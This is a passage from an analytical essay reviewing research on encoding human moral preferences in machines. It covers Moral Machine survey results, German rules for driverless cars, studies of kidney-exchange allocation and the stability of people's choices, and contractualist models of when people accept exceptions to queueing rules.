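| Fitness | Spare the fit | 88.8% ignore it | No preference |
| Social status | Spare high status | 84.7% ignore it | No preference |
| Age | Spare the young | About 80% treat equally | Spare the young |
| Lawfulness | Spare the lawful | 53.1% spare the lawful | Spare the lawful |
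| Number | Spare more | Spare more was the most common answer | Spare more |

The figures for fitness, status and lawfulness come from the second study, which used blunter wording. Awad and colleagues concede that people's choices about status differed clearly from what they say they want, and call the choices a possible implicit bias.

Both methods suggest that people want the car to save more lives and, when they can say so, don't want it to discriminate by sex, fitness or status. The methods conflict mainly over age, and neither the sliders nor the "treat equally" option tests people's views on it neutrally. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier forced choices, which may have kept people from moving it to the middle. "Treat equally" sounds fair and leaves out what happens to the child. The list of permitted answers is part of how a question is presented, and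 here it changes what most people appear to believe about age.

### German rules and the law

In 2017 an ethics commission on automated driving, appointed by the German government, published what Awad and colleagues describe as the first official guidelines on the subject. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, which matches the Moral Machine's results. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between victims based on personal features such as age. Rule 9 also leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but it forbids those who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who are not involved.

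The commission's ban on using age contradicts one of the three strongest preferences in the data. Awad and colleagues say that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash the first time a car kills a child to spare an adult. They don't claim that the commission was wrong.

They also say that their results limit how far the rule about uninvolved people generalises, because people in poorer countries with weaker institutions are more tolerant of jaywalkers. This confuses whether the rule is popular with whether it is right. The finding suggests that the rule would be less popular in some countries, but disagreement does not refute it, because it is a rule about what cars may do and not a prediction about opinion.

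The commission could only advise, but in 2021 the German parliament put the central idea into the Road Traffic Act. The Act requires a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that gives the protection of human life the highest priority. When a danger to one person or another is unavoidable, the system must not weigh them by personal characteristics. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban.

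A manufacturer could not lawfully put the Moral Machine's weights for age, sex, fitness or status into a car covered by these rules, however accurately they reflect public opinion. Noothigattu and colleagues' system allows for this, since it uses the vote only in cases the law does not settle, but the rules would leave far fewer choices to the vote. A ban on weighing personal characteristics does not in itself stop a car from taking the number of people into account. It is less clear how the ban applies to someone who crosses on red, because that is an act rather than a personal characteristic. Bigman and Gray's participants were also most evenly divided on this feature.

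## Kidney allocation: matching people's choices or their reasoning

There are too few kidneys for everyone who needs one, so somebody always has to decide which patient gets the next, whereas a self-driving car may never have to choose between two people. American kidney allocation policy already takes age into account to some extent, although German law forbids driverless cars to do so. A group of researchers centred on Duke University has studied how the public would allocate kidneys. They began by imitating people's choices, found that the choices were less stable than this method assumes, and have since tried to model the reasoning behind them.

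### Breaking ties in a kidney exchange

Some patients have a friend or relative who is willing to give them a kidney but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange lets these patients trade donors. If each of two patients can use the other's donor, both can have a transplant. Three or four patients and their donors can also trade in a circle. In a large pool, nobody could work out by hand which trades would help the most patients, so exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms.

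There are often several ways to help the same number of patients. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, and two other pairs each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. The first pair can trade with either of the others but not both, and a standard algorithm picks one of the two trades arbitrarily. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) wanted the algorithm to break such ties as the public would.

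They first asked 100 people to name four attributes that an allocation policy should consider and four that it should ignore. Participants listed age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. They listed health-related behaviour 53 times against 5, and general health 44 times against 9. They mentioned dependents (18 against 5) and criminal record (9 against 4) much less often.

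The researchers kept the top three attributes and gave each of them two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. This makes eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, and 289 new participants judged every pair. Freedman and colleagues then gave each kind of patient a score p, with

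P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

This is the pairwise-choice formula in another form, with p as the exponential of the score v. The fitted scores were:

| Age | Drinking | Other illness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Skin cancer | 0.236 |
| 30 | Heavy | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | Heavy | Skin cancer | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Skin cancer | 0.024 |
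| 70 | Heavy | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | Heavy | Skin cancer | 0.003 |

The model predicts, for example, that 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second. Taking logarithms converts the scores to the units used for driving. In these units, being 70 lowers a patient's score by between 2.2 and 2.7, heavy drinking by between 1.8 and 2.3, and skin cancer by between 1.1 and 1.4, whatever the patient's other attributes. One number per attribute would therefore have summarised the pooled choices quite well. But the survey used only two values for each attribute, so it could not show whether people think five drinks a day is much worse than three or hardly worse at all.

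The adapted algorithm first finds the largest number of patients it can help. Among the solutions that help that many, it picks the one with the highest total score. The researchers didn't let the scores affect how many patients get a kidney, because they had never asked anyone to choose between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another.

Although the scores only broke ties, in simulations of five years of matching, the highest-scoring patients got a match nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. Without the scores, all eight kinds of patient had about the same chance, roughly 62%. Nearly all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match, such as those in which the patient has blood type O. The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order, so the sizes of the scores hardly mattered.

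An imitator used this way therefore needs only to get the order right. The order is least certain when two scores are close, which is also when people might answer differently if asked again.

Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and don't recommend using these scores in a real exchange, which would need input from patients, donors and surgeons. They also warn that moral judgements are inconsistent, both between people and within one person.

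### How often people change their answers

Surveys of moral preferences almost always ask each question once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 choices between two kidney patients. Six cases recurred, with the patients swapped from left to right and their attributes reordered to make the repetition harder to notice. Three were meant to be easy and three controversial.

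After excluding people who answered fewer than 300 questions, the researchers analysed 19 participants in a first study and 52 in a second. The second study used five attributes: the years of life the patient would gain, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, weekly working hours after the transplant, and weight. In one controversial case, Patient A would gain ten years of life, had one dependent, had waited five years and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents, had waited three years and was obese. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time.

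The researchers measured stability as the share of a participant's answers to a repeated case that went to the patient the participant chose more often. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% in the easy cases and between 85.8% and 87.9% in the controversial ones. Only five of the 52 participants answered every repeated case the same way each time.

A stability of 86% is less impressive than it sounds, because the lowest possible value is 50%. Someone who tossed a coin at each of 20 presentations would score about 59%. The reported averages and spreads imply that two randomly chosen answers by the same participant to the same controversial case would differ about one time in five.

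Haste doesn't seem to explain the reversals. Answers that went against a participant's usual choice took a median of eight seconds, compared with six for the others. Participants also had to confirm each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of the repeated trials, so most reversals were probably not slips. The number of differences between the patients can't explain much either. The patients in one easy case differed in all five attributes, as they did in the controversial cases, yet answers to it were 99% stable.

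The closeness of the choice was the best predictor of how stable a participant's answers were. The researchers measured closeness by estimating each participant's weights for the attributes and calculating how far one patient led the other. In the controversial cases, larger leads correlated with more stable answers (0.43), as the pairwise-choice formula predicts. But the researchers seem to have estimated the weights partly from the repeated answers themselves, which would inflate the correlation somewhat.

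Easy cases reveal little about a person's preferences, because almost everybody gives the same answer. Hard cases can reveal how much weight a person gives one attribute against another, but they are also the cases where the person's answer may change from day to day. Some survey methods save time by using active learning, which chooses each new question according to what the earlier answers left unclear. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the usefulness of active learning depends on the modelling assumptions and on how much a person's answers vary.

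Boerstler and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decide. They fitted a separate model to each participant's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same participant agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average. Part of the disagreement is an artefact, because 60 answers are too few to estimate a model precisely. When the researchers generated answers from a fixed rule, the fitted models still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. So the changes in people's answers account for perhaps nine of the 20 percentage points of disagreement.

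Models of different participants agreed on 73.4% of pairs, and the researchers find it surprising that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with others. But the gap would probably be wider with equal amounts of data, because the models of different participants used all of each person's sessions and so contained less random error than the models of single sessions.

People may also change their answers because they are indifferent. A person who thinks two patients equally deserving could pick either one on different days without being inconsistent, but forced choices like those in the Moral Machine hide this indifference. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), people could leave the decision to chance. In that study, 67.6% of participants gave the kidney to the patient who had never engaged in harmful behaviour, 3.2% chose the other patient, and about 29% preferred a random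 choice. Language models chose the first patient much less often, in 9.4% of trials for models that write out their reasoning and 24.7% for the others.

If the data showed that people were indifferent, a machine could break the tie at random. A model trained on forced choices would instead turn a small accidental majority, such as 52.9%, into a fixed priority for one kind of patient.

### What people say they are doing

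Repeated choices can show that a person wavers, but not what she was weighing up. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues therefore interviewed 20 members of the American public, who imagined that they sat on a hospital committee designing rules for kidney allocation. Participants said which attributes should count, chose between the patients in each of three pairs, and explained their choices aloud. Two of the pairs came from the controversial cases in the stability study.

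Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or treated an attribute in some other non-linear way. Some cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One said the suffering was enormous whether one child or two lost a parent, and didn't want to weigh the two cases against each other. Others counted waiting time only once it approached five years. The interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and at least some used that figure as their threshold. They might have used a different threshold, or none, if they had been briefed differently.

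Participants relied on several kinds of heuristic, a simple rule that ignores some of the information:

- Some ignored a difference that seemed too small to matter, such as two years on the waiting list.
- Some decided by the single most important attribute and looked at the next one only if the patients were close on the first.
- Some gave each patient points. One participant counted three advantages for Patient A and two for Patient B, gave extra weight to dependents and years of life, and chose A.

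The importance of one attribute could also depend on another. Two participants said that child dependents matter only if they are young, or if the patient is young enough to have young children. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other respects.

During the interview, four participants changed their minds about what should count. One first said working hours were irrelevant, then began to consider them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Six expressed uncertainty about their judgements.

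Keswani and colleagues conclude that linear models, which multiply each attribute by a weight and add the results, cannot represent these ways of deciding. That's right about thresholds and attributes that affect one another. But when the interviewers described five strategies and asked which came closest to participants' own, many chose the one that involved assigning weights and adding them up. They could say which attributes weighed more but not by how much. A linear model may therefore fairly describe what some people are trying to do, even if they take shortcuts.

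### Edit each feature, then compare

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a model designed to represent such shortcuts and learn them from one person's choices. The model first edits each attribute, for example by turning the number of dependents into "none" or "some", or by giving each further year of life less weight than the one before. It then combines the edited attributes and compares the two patients.

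They derive this structure from axioms, which are conditions that a person's choice probabilities should meet:

1. Swapping the order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
2. The probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C.
3. For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there could be another patient who would make the choice come out with exactly that probability. This is a technical condition that makes the mathematics work.
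4. If two separate changes to a patient each have a known effect on the choice, the effect of making both changes follows from those two effects.
5. A weaker version of the fourth axiom allows exceptions for certain attributes, which can change how the person treats the others.

The first three axioms imply that each patient has a score and that the probability of choosing one patient depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding the fourth makes the score a sum with one part for each attribute:

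P(A over B) = σ(Σ [h_i(a_i) − h_i(b_i)])

Here a_i and b_i are the values of attribute i for the two patients, h_i is the editing rule for that attribute, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the difference into a probability. If σ is the logistic curve, this is the pairwise-choice formula with a flexible score. If each editing rule also multiplies its attribute by a weight and does nothing else, the result is ordinary logistic regression, the usual linear model for choices like these.

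Replacing the fourth axiom with the fifth lets the editing rule for one attribute depend on the patient's value for another. In the model fitted to one participant in the stability study, the decades of life a patient would gain counted only if that patient had no dependents, and going from no dependents to one mattered far more than going from one to two. Logistic regression showed only that dependents and drinking mattered most to this participant and that past crimes hardly mattered.

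### What a linear model misses

To test whether their method can recover a rule, Cousins and colleagues invented five decision-makers who follow heuristics reported in the interviews. The first, DM1, gives a patient one point for gaining more years of life than the other patient, one for having dependents, and one for having waited more than six years. The researchers add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the difference in points, and DM1 chooses the patient who is then ahead.

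Suppose two patients would gain the same number of years, so neither gets the first point. Patient A has one dependent and has waited seven years, while Patient B has three dependents and has waited five.

A linear model must give each additional dependent the same weight, and likewise each additional year of waiting. Suppose patients have zero to three dependents and have waited one to ten years, with all values equally common. The straight lines that best fit DM1's rules then give about 0.3 points per dependent and 0.15 points per year.

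| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Dependents | 1 | 3 |
| Years waiting | 7 | 5 |
| Points from DM1's rule | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Points from the linear model | 0.30 + 1.05 = 1.35 | 0.90 + 0.75 = 1.65 |

When A leads by one point, DM1 chooses A 84% of the time. The linear model gives B a lead of 0.3 points and predicts that DM1 will choose A only 38% of the time. It adds points for two extra dependents of B's that DM1 ignores, and it cannot represent the jump at six years.

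In most pairs, however, the patient with more dependents or the longer wait gets at least as many points under both models, so the linear model usually picks the right patient. In the researchers' own simulation, it predicted 74% of DM1's choices and the two-stage model predicted 76%. Noise limits the accuracy of any model, and even someone who knew the rule exactly would mispredict 16% of choices when one patient leads by a single point.

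The two-stage model can't represent every heuristic from the interviews either. One interviewee put years of life first and considered dependents only if the patients were close on years. Suppose "close" means within five years:

- Patient A would gain 10 years and has two dependents.
- Patient B would gain 14 years and has one dependent.
- Patient C would gain 18 years and has none.

This interviewee would choose A over B and B over C, because the two patients in each pair would gain a similar number of years and the one chosen has more dependents. But the interviewee would choose C over A, because C would gain eight more years. These preferences form a circle, which a model that gives each patient a single score cannot reproduce. The driving simulator choices showed no evidence of such circles, but this interviewee's rule is a reason to look for them in kidney choices.

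The same limit affects tallying, or choosing the patient whom more attributes favour. Whether an attribute favours a patient also depends on the other patient, so editing each patient separately loses some information about how they compare. DM5, which decides purely by tallying, was the only one of the five whose choices the two-stage model did not predict better than competing models did.

### Accuracy barely improves

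The researchers tested the model on the choices of 15 participants from the first stability study and 40 from the second. They left out the repeated cases, then trained a separate model on 70% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average accuracy of the probabilistic two-stage model and some competing models.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated decision-makers |
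|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Free curve for each attribute | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The two-stage model clearly outperforms logistic regression only on the simulated decision-makers, which the researchers designed to use heuristics. On real people, it is no better in the first study and a negligible one percentage point better in the second, so logistic regression would be enough for someone who only wanted to predict choices.

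Several things could explain this. Attributes in the first study had only three values each, so a threshold would be hard to detect. People also contradict themselves, and no model can reliably predict an answer that a person might reverse the next day. Most participants may also have weighed the attributes roughly linearly.

The model did reach high accuracy with fewer training examples than its rivals, especially for the simulated decision-makers. This would help if doctors or patients had time for only a few dozen questions. It may need fewer examples because it requires each attribute's effect to run in one direction, which prevents it from fitting much of the noise. But this requirement also excludes some reasonable views. For example, the weights in the second stability study ranged from underweight to very morbidly obese, and someone might prefer patients of normal weight to those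 at either end.

### Are these the rules people used?

The two-stage model is only slightly more accurate, so the case for it rests mainly on what it explains. Cousins and colleagues argue that it is more faithful to people's reasoning and that users can read and check the rules it recovers. For the simulated decision-makers, the recovered rules matched well with the ones the researchers had programmed. The researchers report no such comparison for the real participants. Those participants' choices came from the stability study, while the accounts of how people reason came from interviews with other people.

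The participant who seemed to ignore years of life for patients with dependents shows why this matters. The rule is rather strange, because it implies that a parent's extra decades don't count at all. It might be the participant's considered view, a shortcut for complicated choices, or a pattern that the model found in noisy answers. This participant was unusually hard to predict. The two-stage model got 78% of the choices right and logistic regression 76%, a difference smaller than the variation between random splits of the data.

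The axioms are conditions on choice probabilities, so they don't settle whether the model matches people's reasoning either. Two people can meet all of them and make identical choices while going through different mental steps. One might compare the patients attribute by attribute, while the other forms an overall impression of each patient. The two-stage model would predict both people's choices equally well.

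Researchers could easily collect independent evidence. They could fit the model to a person's choices, show her the recovered rule alongside some false ones, and ask which is hers. They could also hide each attribute until she clicks on it and see whether she skips the ones she ignores according to the model. Self-reports would need some caution because, as Keswani and colleagues note, people may not mention every consideration that influenced them. But if the clicks, reports and fitted rules were all consistent, the claim of process fidelity would be much stronger. Cousins and colleagues say that user studies are still needed to find out whether people understand and trust the models.

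### Does trust require similar reasoning?

One interviewee worried about AI because "they don't think like a human" and might rank patients by different priorities. Both groups of researchers build on this concern. They argue that there is no correct answer to test a kidney allocation system against, so people can trust it only if they can examine how it decides. They also cite Lima and others, who found that people expect a machine to justify its moral decisions as fully as a human would.

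This argument supports a machine whose reasoning people can understand, which need not be a machine that reasons as they do. A linear model is easy to read, and a doctor who saw that it gave a third dependent as much weight as the first could object, even though the model doesn't reason as she does. The advantage of the two-stage model is that, if it describes her reasoning correctly, she will recognise her own rule and can correct it where it goes wrong. With a linear approximation, she would have to work out which of its odd features came from her reasoning and which came from making the model linear.

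Process fidelity might also help predict choices in new cases, but only if the model represented people's reasons as well as their editing rules. Some interviewees counted heavy drinking against patients because it suggested that the patients would not look after the new kidney, and others because they held the patients responsible for their illness. The two groups might make the same choices and produce the same fitted curve for drinking. If a hospital added information about which patients had successfully completed treatment for alcoholism, the first group would have a reason to drop the penalty for those patients, while the second might keep it. A two-stage model fitted to the old choices could not predict this difference, though a short conversation with each person would probably reveal it.

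The interviews also contain evidence against the idea that people want a machine that thinks like them. Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and some valued it because it might be more impartial than they were. One hoped it would spare people the guilt of deciding. Seventeen wanted cautious use with human oversight, and several said a person should make the final decision. For these participants, oversight may matter more than whether the machine reasons as they do. Interviews with 20 people recruited online can't establish how common these views are, but they do show that people can have reasons to trust a machine other than its similarity to them.

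### Should a faithful model keep people's errors?

If a model copies the way people reason, it may also copy their mistakes. Cousins and colleagues chose axioms that exclude some of these mistakes. The first rules out changing a choice when two options swap places, as people sometimes do, and the second rules out circular preferences. The researchers acknowledge that their axioms describe an ideal process, which a person would prefer to follow if nothing got in the way, and ask whether a machine built on them would match people's real reasoning or an improved version of it.

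For allocating kidneys, an improved version of people's choices seems better than an exact copy. No patient should lose a transplant because her name appeared on the right-hand side of a screen, and the people who made that choice would presumably agree. Keswani and colleagues also want models to leave out noise in how people apply rules they have thought through.

It can be hard to tell from people's choices whether a simplification is an error or a principle. One interviewee considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and had a moral reason for doing so. Correcting this as an error would have replaced the interviewee's view with the researcher's. Another person might use the same rule just to save effort and, on reflection, want each child to count. Because the two people's choices and the rule fitted to them would be identical, a designer would have to ask each person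 why they used the rule before deciding whether to keep it.

Interviewing people may also change their opinions, as it did for the four interviewees who revised theirs while explaining them. The later opinion is usually the better guide because the person has considered more reasons, but she might also have given way to the interviewer or talked herself into a view that she drops the next day. Asking again in a later session, as the stability study did, would help show which of these had happened.

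A kidney exchange also needs one set of priorities for everybody, however well researchers model each individual. Boerstler and colleagues point out that pooling answers can reduce the effect of individuals' inconsistency, though minorities may lose out, as they could in a vote on the Moral Machine's dilemmas. Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses a policy and tries to reach agreement. If an assembly agreed on a rule, such as one point for having any dependents, programmers could put it into the algorithm without inferring it from anyone's choices. Matching how each member had reasoned beforehand would then matter much less than whether the members still accepted the rule after seeing which patients it favoured.

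## Breaking a rule in a queue: models of when exceptions are allowed

If a citizens' assembly agreed on a rule for allocating kidneys, doctors would eventually meet a patient whose situation the members had not foreseen, and would have to decide whether to make an exception. The psychologist Sydney Levine and her collaborators have studied exceptions to an everyday rule, the one against cutting in line. A customer who wants to buy a soda has to queue, but one who has dropped a spoon can usually ask for another without waiting.

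Some researchers explain exceptions to queueing rules with ideas from contractualism, and have gradually extended the explanation to rules in general. Their work is probably the most ambitious attempt yet to explain moral judgement across contexts.

### Twenty-five reasons to cut in line

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of 301 after attention checks. Each participant read about a queue at a deli (12 stories), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In one story a diabetic urgently needs sugar, and in another a technician has to ask the cashier about a broken oven.

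Participants said whether cutting in was acceptable. They rated how it would affect the person cutting in, the first, middle and last people in line, and the whole line combined, on a scale from -50 (a lot worse off) to +50 (a lot better off). They also said how people would fare if everyone in the same situation cut in.

No simple rule fits the answers. People who applied "no cutting" strictly would refuse everyone, and those who applied it only to customers wanting the main service, such as food at the deli, would let the technician through but refuse the diabetic. However, *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022), which used a larger set of these stories, reports that 88% of 86 people would let the diabetic go first. Only 5% would do the same for a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours. Other stories divided people more evenly.

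The rating about everyone cutting in correlated more strongly with people's judgements than any other rating. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that people ask themselves "what if everyone did this?" when they judge. The judgement could also influence the rating, since someone who already disapproves of the person cutting in may say it would be terrible if everybody did it.

Half the participants gave their ratings before judging and half afterwards, and the order made no significant difference to the judgements in any story. The researchers suggest that people make the evaluations whether or not they are asked to. But the order would also make no difference if the evaluations played no part in judgement. With only about 50 people per story in each order, the test could have missed a moderate effect.

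Ratings of the benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable effect on judgements. The researchers conclude that participants generally thought only about the cost to others. This is hard to reconcile with the case of the diabetic, whom people presumably let through because of the need for sugar. A likelier explanation is that the question about benefit failed to measure need. The reason for cutting in had no clear effect on the benefit ratings, so participants seem to have given the diabetic and an ordinary sandwich buyer similar ratings, perhaps because both get served sooner.

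Awad and colleagues built a graphical model from these results. Arrows from the facts of a story to people's evaluations, and from those evaluations to the verdict, represent slow, deliberate thinking. An arrow directly from a fact to the verdict represents a quick judgement that ignores the details. In their invented example, John never lets anyone cut in line at the airport, but elsewhere he allows it if he is on time himself.

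The model includes a direct arrow from the location because participants judged cutting in at the airport differently than at the deli or bathroom. But the airport stories also gave different reasons for cutting in, so those reasons may explain the difference instead.

*When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the study, reports that the model predicts participants' judgements more accurately than standard machine learning methods. The comparison concerns judgements about queues, so it does not show how well the model would transfer to another rule. A follow-up, *Flexibility in Moral Cognition*, also concerns queues but presents them differently. Participants watched clips from a video game in which characters sometimes queue for water, and judged whether cutting in was acceptable.

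### What if everyone did that?

Levine and others proposed in 2020 that people sometimes judge an act by universalization, which means imagining a world in which everyone feels free to do the same and allowing the act if things would go well there. This resembles a test that Immanuel Kant proposed for moral principles. Awad and colleagues count it as a form of contractualism because it tests whether people are claiming a privilege that they couldn't grant to everyone else.

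An example with invented numbers shows how universalization differs from adding up the consequences of one act. Suppose a deli serves 100 people at lunch. Two of them drop a spoon, and each replacement takes 10 seconds. Forty want only a soda, which takes 30 seconds. If one soda buyer cuts in, hardly anyone would notice the delay. But if all 40 felt free to cut in, they would add 20 minutes of delay, whereas the people with dropped spoons would add only 20 seconds. Under universalization, cutting in is therefore wrong for a soda but acceptable for a spoon.

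The result depends on how one describes the act. "Everyone who wants a soda" covers 40 people, but "everyone who wants a soda and has a bus to catch in two minutes" may cover only one. This is another version of the same-context problem. The experiment asked about everyone "who was in this situation", which left participants to choose the description.

### What would the neighbour accept?

Other exceptions depend on what one particular person would agree to. In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) argue that people sometimes decide by virtual bargaining, which means imagining what the affected people would agree to if they could negotiate. An employee who has spent all Friday helping her supervisor with an emergency might hand in her weekly report late, confident that the supervisor would have agreed. The judgement here depends on imagined consent, which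 the intention model for trolley cases did not include.

The idea comes from research on games in which two players must coordinate without talking. Suppose that if both choose A, one player gets 10 and the other gets 9, while if both choose B, they get 1 and 11 respectively. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Both can work out that the player who would get only 1 would reject B in a negotiation, so both choose A. But A also has the higher total, 19 against 12, so this game alone can't show that people bargain in their heads. Levine and colleagues say that in other games people do not simply choose the highest total.

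Researchers studying rule-breaking used a deliberately strange story in which a stranger offers a man named Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, such as painting the house blue. Most participants will not have met such a case before, so they can't simply recall an earlier verdict. Its unfamiliarity also makes the case hard for context-specific imitation.

Jin and colleagues describe a 2018 study that used this story. It had 360 participants, 60 for each of six offers. Five were sums of money from $100 to $1 million, and the sixth was a threat to kill Hank's son if he refused. The damage ranged from painting a mailbox blue to demolishing the neighbour's house. Only 3% of participants thought Hank could break all the neighbour's windows for $100, while 87% thought he could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save his son. Of the 54 combinations of offer and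 damage that Jin and colleagues used, participants tended to allow 11.

Another 100 people said how much someone would have to be paid to accept each kind of damage voluntarily. A modeller can use these prices to estimate whether a bargain is possible. If the neighbour would accept a blue house for $5,000 (an invented figure), an offer of $1 million leaves plenty for both of them, but an offer of $1,000 is too small for a deal.

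A strict rule against damaging property would forbid Hank from damaging his neighbour's property at any price. A calculation of total benefit would allow it once the money outweighed the damage, whoever kept the money. If people imagine a bargain between Hank and his neighbour, it should matter whether the neighbour gains too. Jin and colleagues report that many people would accept minor damage for $1 million, especially if Hank gave his neighbour a sizeable share. Levine and colleagues conclude that neither traditional rule-based theories nor outcome-based ones can explain their data. The importance of sharing is good evidence against a theory that only adds up benefits, but weaker evidence against one that also values a fair division, since that theory would make the same prediction without any imagined negotiation.

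### From negotiation to stored rules

Simulating a negotiation takes effort, and people often just follow the rule. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) try to explain when people should do one or the other, and recommend the same approach for AI systems. Their ideal is the agreement that everyone affected would reach with full information and unlimited time to negotiate. That agreement is usually impossible to reach, so they argue that people and machines should approximate it with methods that take less effort, and choose a method according to the stakes and the effort it takes.

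They arrange the methods in a grid. Methods further to the right save effort by replacing the negotiation with a simulation or a stored result, and those further down do so by settling many cases at once.

| What the agreement covers | People negotiate | Someone simulates the negotiation | Someone uses a stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | Direct negotiation | Virtual bargaining | Precedents |
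| How much each person's welfare counts | Public health bodies set priorities | Implied valuation | Stored weights, such as equal weight for all |
| A general rule | A legislature debates a law | Universalization | Stored rules |

Implied valuation means working out how much a decision would suggest that the person making it cares about someone else. A driver who parks across a neighbour's gate to save a minute's walk suggests that she puts very little value on the neighbour's time.

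To define the ideal, Levine and colleagues borrow a formula that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. The mutual benefit of an arrangement x for N people is the product of their gains:

benefit(x) = Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δu_N(x)

Here Δu_i(x) is how much better off person i is under x than without cooperation. Multiplying these gains gives lower scores to arrangements that leave someone with very little, because one small factor makes the whole product small. Gains of 5 and 5 give 25, while gains of 9 and 1, which have the same total, give only 9.

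The agent then picks the method m with the highest value of

E[benefit(x_m) − C(m, x_m)]

where x_m is the arrangement that the method leads to, C is the cost of using it, and E is the average over everything the agent is unsure about. The cost can include computing time, the effort of storing a rule, and the trouble of asking people what they want.

### A queue with invented numbers

Suppose Ben is first in line at a deli when Cara walks in. Without cooperation, they would push each other to reach the counter. That outcome has a value of zero, and the gains below are invented.

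| Cara's reason | Arrangement | Ben's gain | Cara's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants a soda | She waits | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| She wants a soda | She goes first | 5 | 4.5 | 22.5 |
| She is diabetic and needs sugar | She waits | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| She is diabetic and needs sugar | She goes first | 5 | 8 | 40 |

The ideal agreement makes Cara wait for a soda but lets her go first for sugar. Suppose the cashier has three ways to decide. Applying the rule against cutting in costs 1 and always makes Cara wait. Simulating a bargain costs 5 and finds the better arrangement nine times in ten. Asking both customers costs 15 and always finds it. Subtracting these costs from the expected products gives:

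| Method | Soda | Sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the rule | 23.0 | 11.0 |
| Simulate a bargain | 18.9 | 32.2 |
| Ask both customers | 9.0 | 25.0 |

Applying the rule works best for the soda request, while simulating a bargain works best for the sugar request. If 95% of requests are like the soda, always applying the rule scores 22.4 on average and always simulating scores 19.5. A cashier who applies the rule by default and simulates a bargain only on hearing the word "diabetic" scores 23.5. The theory therefore depends on a quick way to recognise unusual cases, since a cashier who had to think hard about every request before choosing a method would save little effort.

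The example also shows a technical problem with subtracting the cost of thinking from a product of gains. In Nash's theory, the scale for each person's gains is arbitrary. If all of Cara's numbers were ten times smaller, every product would be ten times smaller and the ranking of arrangements would not change. But the costs of thinking would stay the same, so in the sugar case the rule would score 0.2 and the simulated bargain -1.3, which implies that the cashier should make Cara wait. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to formalise their framework. Anyone who uses it will have to fix a common scale for people's gains and the costs of thinking.

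### When past verdicts should give way

Copying past verdicts belongs in the top right cell of the grid. It is one low-effort method among several, so context-specific imitation has a useful but limited role. Levine and colleagues note that AI developers already rely on it heavily. Much of language model training consists of showing models cases with people's judgements, which teaches them to give the judgement that fits the closest analogy.

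On this view, a precedent or rule summarises what people would agree to, and is reliable only while the facts behind that agreement hold. A sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles may serve no purpose once the emergency is over. A town may ban noise after 10 pm, but if every affected neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve, enforcing the ban protects nobody. In such cases the agent should return to a method that takes more effort, work out what the people affected would agree to now, and store a new rule if the change is likely to last. Levine and colleagues think real negotiation becomes particularly important in new situations that affect many parties.

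The instructions to language models are more definite. The model should simulate a bargain if the situation is unusual and the stakes are at least moderate, and otherwise apply a rule.

A model trained only to imitate verdicts would have difficulty following this advice, because a list of past verdicts doesn't include the facts that the original agreement depended on. Without those facts, the model can't detect when a precedent no longer applies. A designer could store each rule's purpose with the rule, but would then need a theory of what the rule is for.

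This approach also changes the standard for the machine. A designer whose machine imitates human choices treats a common human verdict as correct by definition, at least for the purpose of building the machine. Levine and colleagues treat the ideal agreement as correct, so they can say that most people got a case wrong. However, nobody can observe the ideal agreement, so a designer can only compare the machine with an estimate of it.

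### Testing language models on exceptions

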